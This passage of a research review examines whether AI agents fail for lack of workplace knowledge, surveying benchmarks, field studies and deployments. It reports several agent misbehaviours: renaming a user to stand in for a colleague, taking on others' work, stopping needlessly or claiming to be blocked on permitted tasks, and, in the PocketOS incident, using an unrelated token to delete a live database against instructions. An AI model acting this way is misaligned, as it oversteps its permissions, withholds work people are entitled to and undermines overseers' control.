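The multiples may be misleading, because in each case the contractor took between 64 and 93 minutes longer. That extra time could just as easily be a fixed period of getting to know the code as general slowness. If it is fixed, a contractor who stayed would spend most of it only once, and it would matter much less on a job lasting several hours. The one issue that took a maintainer nearly four hours might have helped settle this, but there is no contractor time for it.

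The contractors also lacked some general technical knowledge. They sometimes didn't know a tool or statistical method that the code used, such as DVC, a program that tracks data files. The AI models knew these tools but struggled with the wider context of the codebase.

This affects how to read METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For METR's longer tasks, those people were mostly contractors who knew the field but had no experience with the particular task. A model with a one-hour horizon can therefore do, about half the time, a task that takes a capable outsider an hour but might take a maintainer five minutes.

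Kwa and colleagues ran three models from 2024 on the repository's issues. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. One issue required only simple comments in ten files. A maintainer finished it in less than five minutes and a contractor spent an hour and a half on it, while the models failed in all of roughly 30 attempts. A model that fails at a maintainer's five-minute job may therefore be no worse than a human newcomer. Newer models may well succeed at this issue, but an employer who treats an hour of horizon as an hour of a maintainer's work will still expect too much.

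A time horizon also doesn't measure learning, because METR designed its tasks to need little context. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a model with a one-month horizon could pick up context as an employee does, since new hires begin to produce value after around a month. That may be right, but completing a long, self-contained project is different from learning how a workplace operates. New hires also still have much to learn when they begin to be useful. The newcomer in the illustration above is at only 57% after a month.

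### An assistant trained on experienced workers' chats

If newcomers take months to get up to speed because they must rediscover what their colleagues do, a tool that has learned from those colleagues should shorten that time. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied such a tool at a large American software company. Their data covered 5,172 support workers, mostly in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' technical questions by chat. The tool, built on the language model GPT-3, read each conversation and suggested replies that workers could use, edit or ignore. It also supplied links to the company's internal documents.

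The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two people could run the training sessions, so workers on the same team got access in different months. The researchers compared the change in each worker's output after getting the assistant with the change among workers who didn't have it yet, adjusting for how long each person had been in the job.

Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers improved by about 30%, while the best and most experienced gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. Workers with the assistant and two months on the job did as well as those without it who had been there for more than six months.

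Brynjolfsson and colleagues give several reasons to think that the assistant passed on experienced workers' habits. Its developer had trained it on past chats labelled with their outcomes, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. After the assistant arrived, weaker workers began to write more like stronger ones. Workers who followed its suggestions more closely gained more. When technical faults stopped the assistant from working, workers were still more productive than before they had used it, especially those who had followed its advice closely. They therefore seem to have learned something from it.

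Other things probably helped too. The assistant improved workers' English, and a link to the right document can save time without passing on anyone's unwritten habits. Managers also chose who got access first, although a small randomised pilot gave similar results. Some of what top performers do, such as asking more questions before offering a solution, would be useful at any company.

Even so, the study is evidence that long experience isn't the only way to acquire this knowledge. Part of what people learned between their second and sixth months was apparently available in old chats, and a model that is fairly weak by today's standards could extract it without anyone writing it down as rules. Support chats are an unusually favourable case because most of the work is conversation and the company keeps a copy. The assistant gave no suggestions when there were too few past chats about a topic.

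A human was still doing the job, too, so the study doesn't measure how well the model would have done alone. Results may also differ elsewhere. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where AI help could improve workers' conversations with customers without helping them resolve the underlying problem more often. The AI help also disrupted the work of top performers.

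### Giving people and agents the same test

A direct comparison would put an AI agent and human newcomers into the same job. Research on open software projects does this only in part. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) compares code changes proposed by agents with changes proposed by people, using only repositories that had at least ten of each, so both groups worked on the same projects. But it doesn't pair individual changes, so the agents may have had easier ones. Many of the people may also have known the code for years.

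An office that processes claims could run a stricter test. It would hire several people who had done similar work elsewhere, give them and the agent the same logins, manuals, old files and permission to ask questions, and assign incoming claims at random. Experienced staff would mark the results without knowing who had produced them, and return the same kind of comments to everyone. The markers should be insiders. When METR had people score the attempts on its own issues, maintainers agreed closely with one another (correlations of 0.88 to 0.91), but contractors did not (0.50 to 0.60).

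The office would also need to set the standard in advance. It might require newcomers to reach 90% of the established staff's accuracy over 50 claims, with a fixed share of unusual ones. It would then record how many claims and hours each newcomer needed to reach the standard. It should also report each newcomer's starting accuracy, because an agent that meets the standard on its first day is useful but hasn't shown that it can learn.

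Reading speed would distort the result if the office counted only hours. Suppose it has 5,000 old case files of 1,000 words each. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need 333 hours, or about eight working weeks, to read them all, while an agent could process them far faster. If the office counted only new claims handled, the agent would seem to have learned from almost nothing. The fairest approach is to keep separate counts of old cases read and new claims handled, and to report hours for both.

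Parallel copies of an agent cause a similar problem. If a hundred copies each handle one claim in the same hour, each gains the experience of only one claim unless they share what they find. If they do share it, the office should count all hundred claims as experience, including the ones the copies got wrong. Calendar time would still be worth reporting, since an employer may care more about how soon the agent is ready than about how many cases that took.

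The comparison also depends on whether newcomers can ask colleagues questions. Human newcomers learn much of what they know this way, so an agent that can't ask anyone may fail because it lacks access, even if it would have learned quickly from the answers. But an agent that sends 300 questions a day is relying on its colleagues' knowledge and taking up their time. The office could run the test both with and without questions, and subtract the time colleagues spend helping from each newcomer's output.

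The time spent reviewing an agent's work can cancel out the benefit of a cheap and fast worker. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score each attempt, and they could have fixed several of the issues themselves in five minutes. For those issues, reviewing two attempts would take a maintainer longer than making the fix.

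## Testing agents in simulated companies

A trial like that in a working claims office would let an unproven agent handle real people's benefits. Researchers mostly avoid this by giving agents work in a simulated company that has the files, systems, messages and staff roles of a real one. They can reset the company for each agent, and a wrong email harms nobody. But a simulated company contains only what its builders put in it, which is a serious limitation for studying knowledge that nobody has written down.

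### TheAgentCompany

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software start-up using ordinary office programs for storing code, storing documents, tracking projects and messaging staff (RocketChat). The agent has a browser, a code editor and a command line. It can also message its colleagues, who are language models playing employees, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. The benchmark has 175 tasks in areas such as software development, project management, finance and human resources.

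Each task has checkpoints worth a certain number of points. In one software task, the agent has to copy a code repository, build the program and start a server. Simple programs verify most checkpoints, and a language model judges the less clear-cut ones. The score for a task is

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × F

where F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns four points out of five therefore scores 0.4, because the formula deliberately favours finished work.

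*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025) reports that the best early agent, using Claude 3.5, fully completed 24% of the tasks. Xu and colleagues later got 30.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or 39.3% with partial credit. Those two figures imply that the agent earned, on average, about a quarter of the available points on the tasks it failed. AnotherWrapper's *The Agent Company*, a third-party table of scores, lists 52.4% for a DeepSeek model but doesn't make clear whether that includes partial credit, so the score is hard to compare with the earlier results.

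Many of the failures were unrelated to knowledge of the company. One agent got stuck because it couldn't close a welcome pop-up. Another asked a colleague whom to introduce itself to next, got a name, and then stopped without contacting that person. When an agent couldn't find the right person in RocketChat, it changed another user's name to that person's.

Agents did better at software tasks than at administrative and financial tasks that most people would find easier. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a lot of code is public, while administrative work mostly stays inside companies and so is missing from training data. That would support the sceptical argument. But developers have also put more effort into coding, and many of the office tasks required using awkward web software or gathering information from several people. Milsom, who extended the benchmark to wealth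 management, found that agents had more trouble with things like finding files and delivering the output than with arithmetic. Clearer instructions generally helped.

### Later tests and higher scores

Newer models do much better on tests of this general kind. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agents on tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, and the best agent completed 24.0% of them. Mercor, the company behind the test, reports 43.5% for Claude Opus 5 in *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*.

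*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) had language models play the staff of 23 organisations and turned the resulting work into 406 tasks. GPT-6 Astra met every requirement on 74.4% of them, and GPT-5.2 did so on 21.2%. GPT-6 Astra missed at least one critical requirement on about a fifth of the tasks.

CRMArena-Pro covers a narrower kind of work, with customer and sales records. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) describes it as extending an earlier benchmark, CRMArena, to longer conversations and tests of whether agents keep information confidential.

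The best scores from different benchmarks can't be combined to show a trend, because the tasks differ. Comparisons between models within OfficeTown are sounder. However, OfficeTown supplies the files for each task, about 45 on average, so the agent has less to search through than an employee with access to everything the company has stored.

### Four causes of failure

A score doesn't show why an agent failed, and the reason matters for the argument about unwritten knowledge. The table separates four causes.

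| Cause | How to recognise it | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge absent | Nothing the agent can open states or implies it | Someone who knows has to supply it |
| Present but not found | The agent never opened the record | Better search, or advice on where to look |
| Found but not recognised as decisive | The agent read the record but relied on another one | Knowing which records the company goes by |
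| Known but badly executed | The agent had the right answer but acted wrongly | A more reliable agent, or clearer instructions |

An agent's failure best supports the sceptical argument when the knowledge it needed is missing from the records, because the agent then has to learn it from people or from experience. If the agent can't find the right record or doesn't see why it matters, experience would also help, but a search tool or a one-page guide might work as well. Failures caused by bad execution are hardly evidence about local knowledge, though an employer would still have to correct the work.

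Researchers can distinguish the causes of an agent's failure by supplying help in stages. If the agent succeeds once it is given the right file, it had failed to find the file. If someone also has to point out the relevant line, the agent had failed to recognise that the line mattered. If the agent still fails when it is given the answer, it has trouble acting on what it knows.

### Letting an expert choose the files

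Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, tested the first kind of help. They rebuilt a pharmaceutical company, called PharmaCo, from records donated by a real company, and rewrote the records so that nobody could identify its products or staff. Two experts with more than ten years in the industry wrote tasks based on real events at the company. The final set had eight tasks, including an audit of a change of supplier and an assessment of a product's shelf life, with 72 scoring criteria in total.

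In one condition, the agent could see everything a particular employee could have seen on a particular date. For four of the tasks, that meant 775 files. In the other, it saw only the files one of the experts had chosen for the task, typically nine. Three agents, using Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each did every task eight times, four times with all the files and twice with each expert's selection, for a total of 192 runs.

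Agents passed 76.7% of the criteria with an expert's files and 68.0% with all the files. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.0 to 15.6 percentage points, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Evidence access, meaning that the agent opened the records a correct answer depends on, fell further, from 90.4% to 72.8%.

A little arithmetic shows how much of the difference in passes could come from access:

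pass rate = (access × pass rate with evidence) + (no access × pass rate without evidence)

The results below are raw counts. They leave out about 2% of cases, where the logs didn't show whether the agent had read the evidence, and they differ slightly from the headline figures, which come from a statistical model.

- Expert's files: 0.904 × 0.827 + 0.096 × 0.222 = 0.769
- All files: 0.729 × 0.842 + 0.271 × 0.232 = 0.677

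Agents that had read the evidence passed about equally often in both conditions. Keeping the two pass rates from the "all files" line but substituting the higher access rate of 0.904 isolates the effect of access and gives 78.4% before rounding. That is slightly more than agents achieved with the experts' files, so the difference in access is enough to explain the whole gap.

This doesn't prove that finding the evidence would have closed the gap, because the records agents missed may also have been harder to use. GPT-5.6 Sol's results give some reason for doubt. The experts' files raised its access by 22.3 points, the most of any agent. At the average pass rates, this should have raised its result by about 14 points, but it gained only 6.9.

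Choosing files for an agent can also hurt its performance. In a task called validation defense, agents' pass rate on the criteria was 13 points lower when they used the files experts had chosen, although they found the evidence equally often. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had left out related records that agents needed to interpret the evidence.

Switching from one expert's files to the other's changed the pass rate on a task by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest agents. Hua and Lian plausibly conclude that a benchmark's score depends partly on who built it, but the 6.6 points probably overstate the effect. The experts chose the same files for three of the eight tasks, so any differences there must be due to chance. On one of those three, the shelf-life assessment, the reported figures imply pass rates of about 67% and 80%, and no other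 task had a larger difference. Each task was run only six times with each expert's files, so chance could easily produce a difference that large.

An expert who picks nine files out of 775 tells the agent where to look, which is some of what a long-serving employee would know. In PharmaCo, this raised scores by about nine points, but using a better model raised them more. Claude Opus 5 passed 79.5% of criteria with all the files, more than either of the other agents did with an expert's selection. The experts had written the tasks and knew what the answers required, so a colleague's advice in a real office would probably be less precise.

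These percentages measure criteria passed rather than tasks finished. Each task had nine criteria on average, so an agent could pass 68% of the criteria without producing any document fit to sign.

### Answers that no document contains

In WorkWorlds, opening the right record was usually enough. *Era by Eon* tests a harder case, in which the answer depends on a hidden fact that records imply but no document states. Unwritten conventions in code can be similar, since existing code may imply them. Gruenbaum and colleagues work for Eon, which makes the benchmark and publishes its simulated companies for people who build agents. Eon therefore has an interest in showing that agents need such tests.

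The main simulated company has 250 customers, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls. In one question, the agent must work out what service credit (a discount for poor service) a customer called Dovewood Analytics is actually owed on its current contract. An answer is correct only if it gives the right percentage, starting month and number of months.

1. The contract record in Salesforce, the sales system, shows a credit of 0. The contract runs from 19 September 2023 to 19 September 2024.
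2. On a recorded call in August 2024, a salesperson promises the customer a credit that isn't in the contract. It is five percentage points for each month of the contract in which the customer had to open an urgent support ticket, up to 15, starting from the first such month.
3. The support system contains 11 tickets from Dovewood, four of them urgent. They date from December 2023 and March, May and September 2024.
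4. Four months at five points each would make 20%, so the cap reduces the credit to 15%.
5. The credit starts in December 2023 and covers 10 months, through September 2024.

Agents got this right in 10 of 36 attempts. The task is a fair test of whether an agent looks beyond the obvious record, but the scenario is somewhat artificial. The benchmark's code adds the promise to the end of an unrelated call, whereas in a real company people would probably also have emailed or argued about it. It's also debatable whether the customer is "owed" the money. A careful finance clerk might want to know whether salespeople at this company are allowed to make such promises, which is itself local knowledge. An agent that found the promise but decided it wasn't binding would be wrong under the benchmark's rules.

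Eight of the benchmark's questions depend on hidden facts. Gruenbaum and colleagues compared agents' results on these with their results on 27 "computable" questions, where the question or a company document states every rule the agent needs. The four models that did best on the computable questions attempted each of those once and each hidden-fact question three times. Their results are shown below.

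| Model | Computable, with code (of 27) | Hidden facts, with code (of 24) | Hidden facts, without code (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 12 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 2 | 1 |

These models score nearly the same on the computable questions but differ widely on hidden facts. Being able to run code raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the computable questions from 8 to 24. It did not bring a similar gain on hidden facts, since a program can read thousands of records without showing which one the company relies on. The best score on hidden facts, 18 of 24, comes from only eight questions about one company, so small differences between agents mean little.

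The hidden facts varied a lot in difficulty. For one question, the agent has to total a salesperson's current deals using the method from an old report. The report gives results but doesn't explain the method, so the agent has to work it out from the rows. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra got this right in all 12 attempts, and no other model got it right in any. Both models inferred from a document what staff in a real office might say you learn by working there.

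Agents answered two other questions correctly only once in 72 attempts. The first was which of several renewal offers a customer had signed. Each offer shows the last day its price is valid, and only one was still valid on the day of signing. The second was which engineer has the most open tasks on the company's roadmap. There are two roadmap projects, and the agent has to notice that work on one of them stopped some time ago. The paper's abstract gives the number of attempts as 84, but 12 agents making three attempts at each of two questions comes to 72.

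The four best-performing agents made fewer tool calls on these two questions than on any of the others, and never declined to answer. They may have found a plausible record and stopped looking. They seem to have failed to recognise what was decisive, but Gruenbaum and colleagues didn't keep the answers or the tool calls, so the agents may never have opened the right record.

In a third question, two systems show different amounts for the same deal, like the conflicting claim records at the EDD. A field in one system names the other as the authority. Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly in all six attempts, while the other models combined did so in one of 30. Agents therefore differ greatly in how well they notice written clues, and an agent's failure to notice one doesn't mean the knowledge was unavailable.

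Gruenbaum and colleagues think the missing facts are the kind an employee learns in the first few weeks, and suggest giving agents a written list of them. They haven't tested this yet. They also haven't given the eight questions to people, so nobody knows how many a competent newcomer would get right.

### Finding the work as well as doing it

In the tests so far, the agent is given a task, but employees often have to notice for themselves that something needs doing. Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied this at Microsoft in *AutoBuddy*. Their benchmark, AutoBuddy-Bench, simulates an organisation over six months and scatters 120 tasks for 44 employees among their emails, chats, meetings and files.

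The agent first lists what an employee still has to do on a given day. It then tries to do each task it has correctly identified, and scores zero on any it missed. A program compares the workspace before and after, and bases most of the score on what changed, regardless of what the agent claims to have done.

Chen and colleagues ran the same agent with 17 different models, three times each. The overall scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 out of 1. The table shows some of these scores.

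| Model | Tasks missed (of 120) | Average score on tasks found | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 36 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

The weakest models lost much of their credit by failing to find the work. Those in the middle found most of it but often didn't carry it out. The five highest-scoring models missed only three to nine tasks per run and lost most of their credit while doing the work, by sending incomplete content, acting on the wrong record or stopping to ask a question.

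Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-6.1 Sol found nearly everything but scored lower overall than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, because it stopped to ask or reported that it was blocked in 41% of the tasks it attempted.

Stopping to ask counts as a failure on the benchmark, since the agent already has permission to act and has what it needs. Sometimes that seems harsh. In one case, someone emailed an employee asking them to send all unsent invoices of 1,500 or more, and on the same day asked them in chat to send all unsent invoices that were overdue. GPT-6 Luna took these for conflicting versions of one request, asked which rule to follow and sent nothing. It scored zero because the correct response was to carry out both requests. Many managers would prefer a new employee to ask rather than risk sending customers the wrong invoices. On other tasks the questions were clearly unnecessary.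 GPT-6.1 Sol asked for more material every time it had to summarise a list of risks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did all of those tasks perfectly.

Some errors came from poor execution, not from a lack of experience with the company. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on one task even though it correctly worked out which computing jobs had failed and why. The request was for an email, but it reported its findings by chat, having dropped the words "by email" from its own summary of the task.

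Agents also took on work that wasn't theirs or was already done, making 1,663 such mistakes across all the runs. In 60% of these cases, the agent reopened a request that someone had already answered, and in 28% it took on a request addressed to a colleague. These mistakes had no direct effect on the overall score, but in a real office they would waste other people's time and might soon lead the company to revoke the agent's access to the shared mailbox.

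### What simulated companies leave out

The biggest omission from these tests is knowledge that is absent from the records. Researchers deliberately exclude tasks that depend on it, because they need tasks with a correct answer that an agent can reach. *Era by Eon* drops a question if the company's data don't support the answer. Chen and colleagues check that every request specifies what its outcome depends on. In WorkWorlds, one expert's first selection of files for a task lacked an excerpt that all 14 of the task's criteria depended on, so Hua and Lian had the expert add it before the runs. Such checks make the scores easier to interpret, but they prevent the tests from showing how often a real office's records lack something essential. A sceptic could therefore object that even an agent that scored 100% had not been tested on the hard part.

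Another problem with generated companies is that their employees know nothing beyond what the generator produced, so none of them has years of experience that the manual leaves out. PharmaCo is better in this respect because its records come from a real firm, but Hua and Lian built its tasks and criteria so that the surviving records would be enough.

The tests also lack a human comparison. Xu and colleagues wanted to compare their agents with professionals but didn't have the resources. Without one, it's unclear whether an agent that scores 68% is far behind a new employee or slightly ahead. METR's contractors took many times longer than the maintainers on the same code, so a capable outsider could do badly in these companies too.

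The scores mostly measure how well an agent does on its first day, which is roughly p0 in the learning-curve formula. They don't measure T, the speed of learning. Each attempt usually starts from a clean copy of the company, with no memory of earlier attempts. The AutoBuddy agent could save a lesson after a task it had done perfectly, but it did so only after the last task of a simulated day, so no lesson affected a score. Other tests, such as Trainee-Bench, are designed to measure learning.

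Relationships are mostly missing as well. The colleagues in *TheAgentCompany* have job descriptions, but they have no history with one another and no reason to withhold information from a newcomer, the way the star analysts' coworkers did. Simulated companies also tend to settle formal authority in advance. In AutoBuddy-Bench, for example, the agent has permission for every change it makes, so it never has to persuade anyone to approve one.

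Finally, most tests end before an action can have lasting consequences. A benchmark can check that an agent sent the right invoice, but not whether the customer leaves six months later. *MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that business decisions often have no single correct answer that anyone could check in advance. It simulates an online retailer whose market keeps changing even when its agents do nothing. Rivals can match a price cut, and stock and undelivered orders carry over from one period to the next. Researchers can return to a saved moment and try another decision, which they can't do with a real company's archive.

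This makes it possible to test whether agents can handle the consequences of their earlier choices. But the customers and rivals follow rules that the researchers wrote, and Zeng and colleagues warn that agents may learn quirks of the simulator that don't hold in real markets. The simulated market also can't show what happens inside a company when a finance director stops trusting an agent that has embarrassed her once.

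## Reading the results of real deployments

Simulated companies leave out most of the unwritten knowledge that fills real ones, so the results of real AI projects should show how much it matters. Many people in business think these results already show this. INFORMS's *Context is Key* (2026), an opinion article by a data analytics manager, argues that most company agents fail because of the data they work from, not the AI. For example, staff know that "revenue" means different things in different systems, but an agent doesn't. The consultancy Thoughtworks makes the same claim in the title of *Why context is the real bottleneck for AI agents* (2026).

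The evidence in the INFORMS article comes largely from surveys by companies that sell data or automation software. Respondents mostly complained about "data quality", which could mean wrong or missing records as easily as knowledge that nobody wrote down.

### The 95% figure

The best-known figure in this debate comes from MIT's Project NANDA. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, based on a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at conferences. *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), published in Fortune, said that 95% of companies' pilot projects were failing.

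The figures behind this are percentages of organisations, and the interviewees reported them.

| Type of tool | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% counts every organisation that didn't successfully deploy a task-specific tool, including the 40% that never looked at one and another 40% that looked but didn't try one. Among organisations that piloted a task-specific tool, a quarter succeeded, compared with four-fifths of those that piloted a general-purpose chatbot.

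The definition of success also varies. Below the chart, it means a marked and lasting gain in productivity or profit that users or executives had noticed. In the appendix, it means deployment beyond the pilot stage with measurable targets. A tool that saved a little money might meet neither definition, but its return would not be zero. Challapally and colleagues warn that their six-month observation period may be too short for complex systems. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations they interviewed, it represents only two or three organisations.

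The researchers blame the failures on a "learning gap", meaning that most tools don't remember feedback or adapt to the organisation. That would support the sceptical argument, and some interviews fit it. One buyer complained that most vendors don't understand how the firm's approvals work. But when people rated the barriers to wider use, unwillingness to adopt new tools came first, followed by worries about output quality. The researchers also recommend NANDA's own framework for connecting agents as part of the solution, so they have an interest in the diagnosis.

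One interview shows how hard it is to assign a single cause. A law firm had bought a $50,000 contract analysis tool, but one of its lawyers kept drafting with ChatGPT. The tool's vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology. ChatGPT presumably had no more information about her firm than the tool did, so missing local knowledge doesn't explain her choice. She found the purchased tool rigid. For high-stakes contracts, though, she wanted a system that retained her clients' preferences, which ChatGPT didn't do.

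### More agents, but no more firms reporting profit

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, which again relies on respondents' accounts of their own firms. Among firms with at least $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling up their use of agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. But the share of respondents who credited AI with any of their firm's operating profit was still 37%.

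That figure is far above NANDA's 5%, partly because it covers every kind of AI and counts even a small contribution. It also doesn't measure the size of the gains, so a firm where AI's contribution grew from 1% of profit to 4% would count the same in both years. But only about 6% of respondents reported a contribution of at least 5% along with "significant" value, and that share hadn't grown either.

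This result could come from agents that didn't understand the firms they worked in, or from agents that did their work well in firms that hadn't reorganised to benefit from it. Eight in ten respondents said AI made them personally more productive, which fits the second explanation better. About one in five said operating costs were limiting their firm's use of AI.

Tinkoff and colleagues favour slow organisational change as the explanation. Nearly three-quarters of the most successful group said their firms had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others. McKinsey sells advice on such changes, and the successful group had only 92 respondents. Profitable firms may also be better able to afford a redesign.

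### Developers working on code they know

People's estimates of their own productivity can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

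The developers already had the local knowledge that their AI tools lacked. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes: excessive optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable output, and context that the developers knew but the AI didn't use. Only the last is directly about missing local knowledge. Familiarity would matter even if the AI knew everything, because a developer who already knows what to change has less time to save.

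The slowdown may not have lasted. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that 30–50% of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR therefore treats the method as unreliable, but says the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw data suggest.

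If so, developers got faster even though their projects' unwritten conventions had presumably changed little. Newer models may have inferred more of those conventions from the code, or been more reliable overall. Returning developers had also had time to learn the tools.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. His measure was the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company accepts. The researchers had records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of who used the AI tools and how much.

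Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Other things also changed over that period, so He et al. compared developers who had started using AI with colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when someone began using AI, and most of the remaining gain came as they used it more. The size of the effect is uncertain because two other statistical methods gave smaller estimates that weren't significant at the 5% level. Pull request counts are also a poor measure of how useful the work was.

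Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones the estimated gain was only 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This difference would make sense if old code depends more on unwritten knowledge. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of age from that of technology. The company could test the explanation by having veterans write down the conventions of some older repositories and checking whether AI then helped more there than in similar repositories without such notes.

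Reviewing the code became a bottleneck. Pull requests more than tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, and the company passed much of the reviewing to AI. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to acceptance, but did not need more rounds of revision. If agents had often broken unwritten rules, reviewers would probably have sent more of their changes back. However, the share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, so reviewers may have missed some mistakes.

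### What AI companies report about their own work

AI companies have an unusually good chance to supply their agents with local knowledge, since they build the models and own the records. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude for about 60% of their work. Most thought they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. According to the company's logs, people stepped in less often over time, with the average number of human messages per coding session falling from 6.2 to 4.1 between February and August 2025.

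One engineer described a "cold start" problem: Claude starts without much of what people know about how their team's code works, and explaining it can take longer than doing the task. This is direct testimony that local knowledge matters. It also suggests that the engineer could have supplied that knowledge by taking the time to explain it.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that nearly all its engineers used Codex, its coding agent, and that they were merging 70% more pull requests each week. Those figures don't show how often someone had to correct the agent. Both companies sell the tools they reported on, and no outsider has checked either set of figures. The figures also date from 2025, so they probably understate what agents do there now.

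People may intervene less often because an agent knows more, because they have become more willing to accept its work without checking, or because they have given it easier tasks. It would be more informative to measure how often people correct the agent on a fixed set of tasks, and to record whether each correction supplied a local fact.

### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack, while people from Andon Labs handled the goods. Anthropic reported in *Project Vend* (2025) that the shop lost money.

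Some of the mistakes involved local facts. The agent charged $3 for a drink that employees could get free from a nearby fridge. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. After someone pointed out each problem, the agent kept charging for the drink, and it announced an end to the discounts but resumed them within days. Missing knowledge may explain the initial mistakes, but not why the agent continued them after someone told it.

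Other mistakes had nothing to do with the office. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost about $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. Anthropic suggested that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests. A human shopkeeper who depended on the profits would have had a stronger reason to refuse.

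In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop used newer models and mostly stopped losing money. The agent also had better tools, including customer records and a stock system that showed what it had paid for each item. Anthropic required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and considered such procedures especially helpful. A second agent, acting as chief executive, reduced the discounts but still approved most requests for leniency.

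Several things changed at once, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. The purchase costs were local knowledge, but a simple stock system can supply them. Checking a price before quoting it is good practice in any shop. The customers were also unusual, since many enjoyed trying to trick the shopkeeper.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in a test copy of the company's system when it ran into a problem with a credential and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume.

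The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete data. The agent used it to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the database, and Railway's system deleted the live data without asking for confirmation. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

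The agent didn't know what the token could reach. Crane writes that the company didn't know either, so a veteran employee could not have warned the agent. The missing knowledge was about Railway's system and would have been the same at any of Railway's customers, so this is not a clear case of missing local knowledge.

Unreliability was probably part of the cause, because the agent ran the deletion despite written instructions not to guess and not to run destructive commands unless someone asked. When Crane asked for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy and hadn't read Railway's documentation. That reply is weak evidence of why it acted, because a language model can give a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate.

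Permissions clearly mattered too. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had the broadest access available. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion by direct command took effect at once. Railway has since recovered the data and added the same delay to direct commands. With that delay or a token with narrower access, the same wrong guess would have done little harm.

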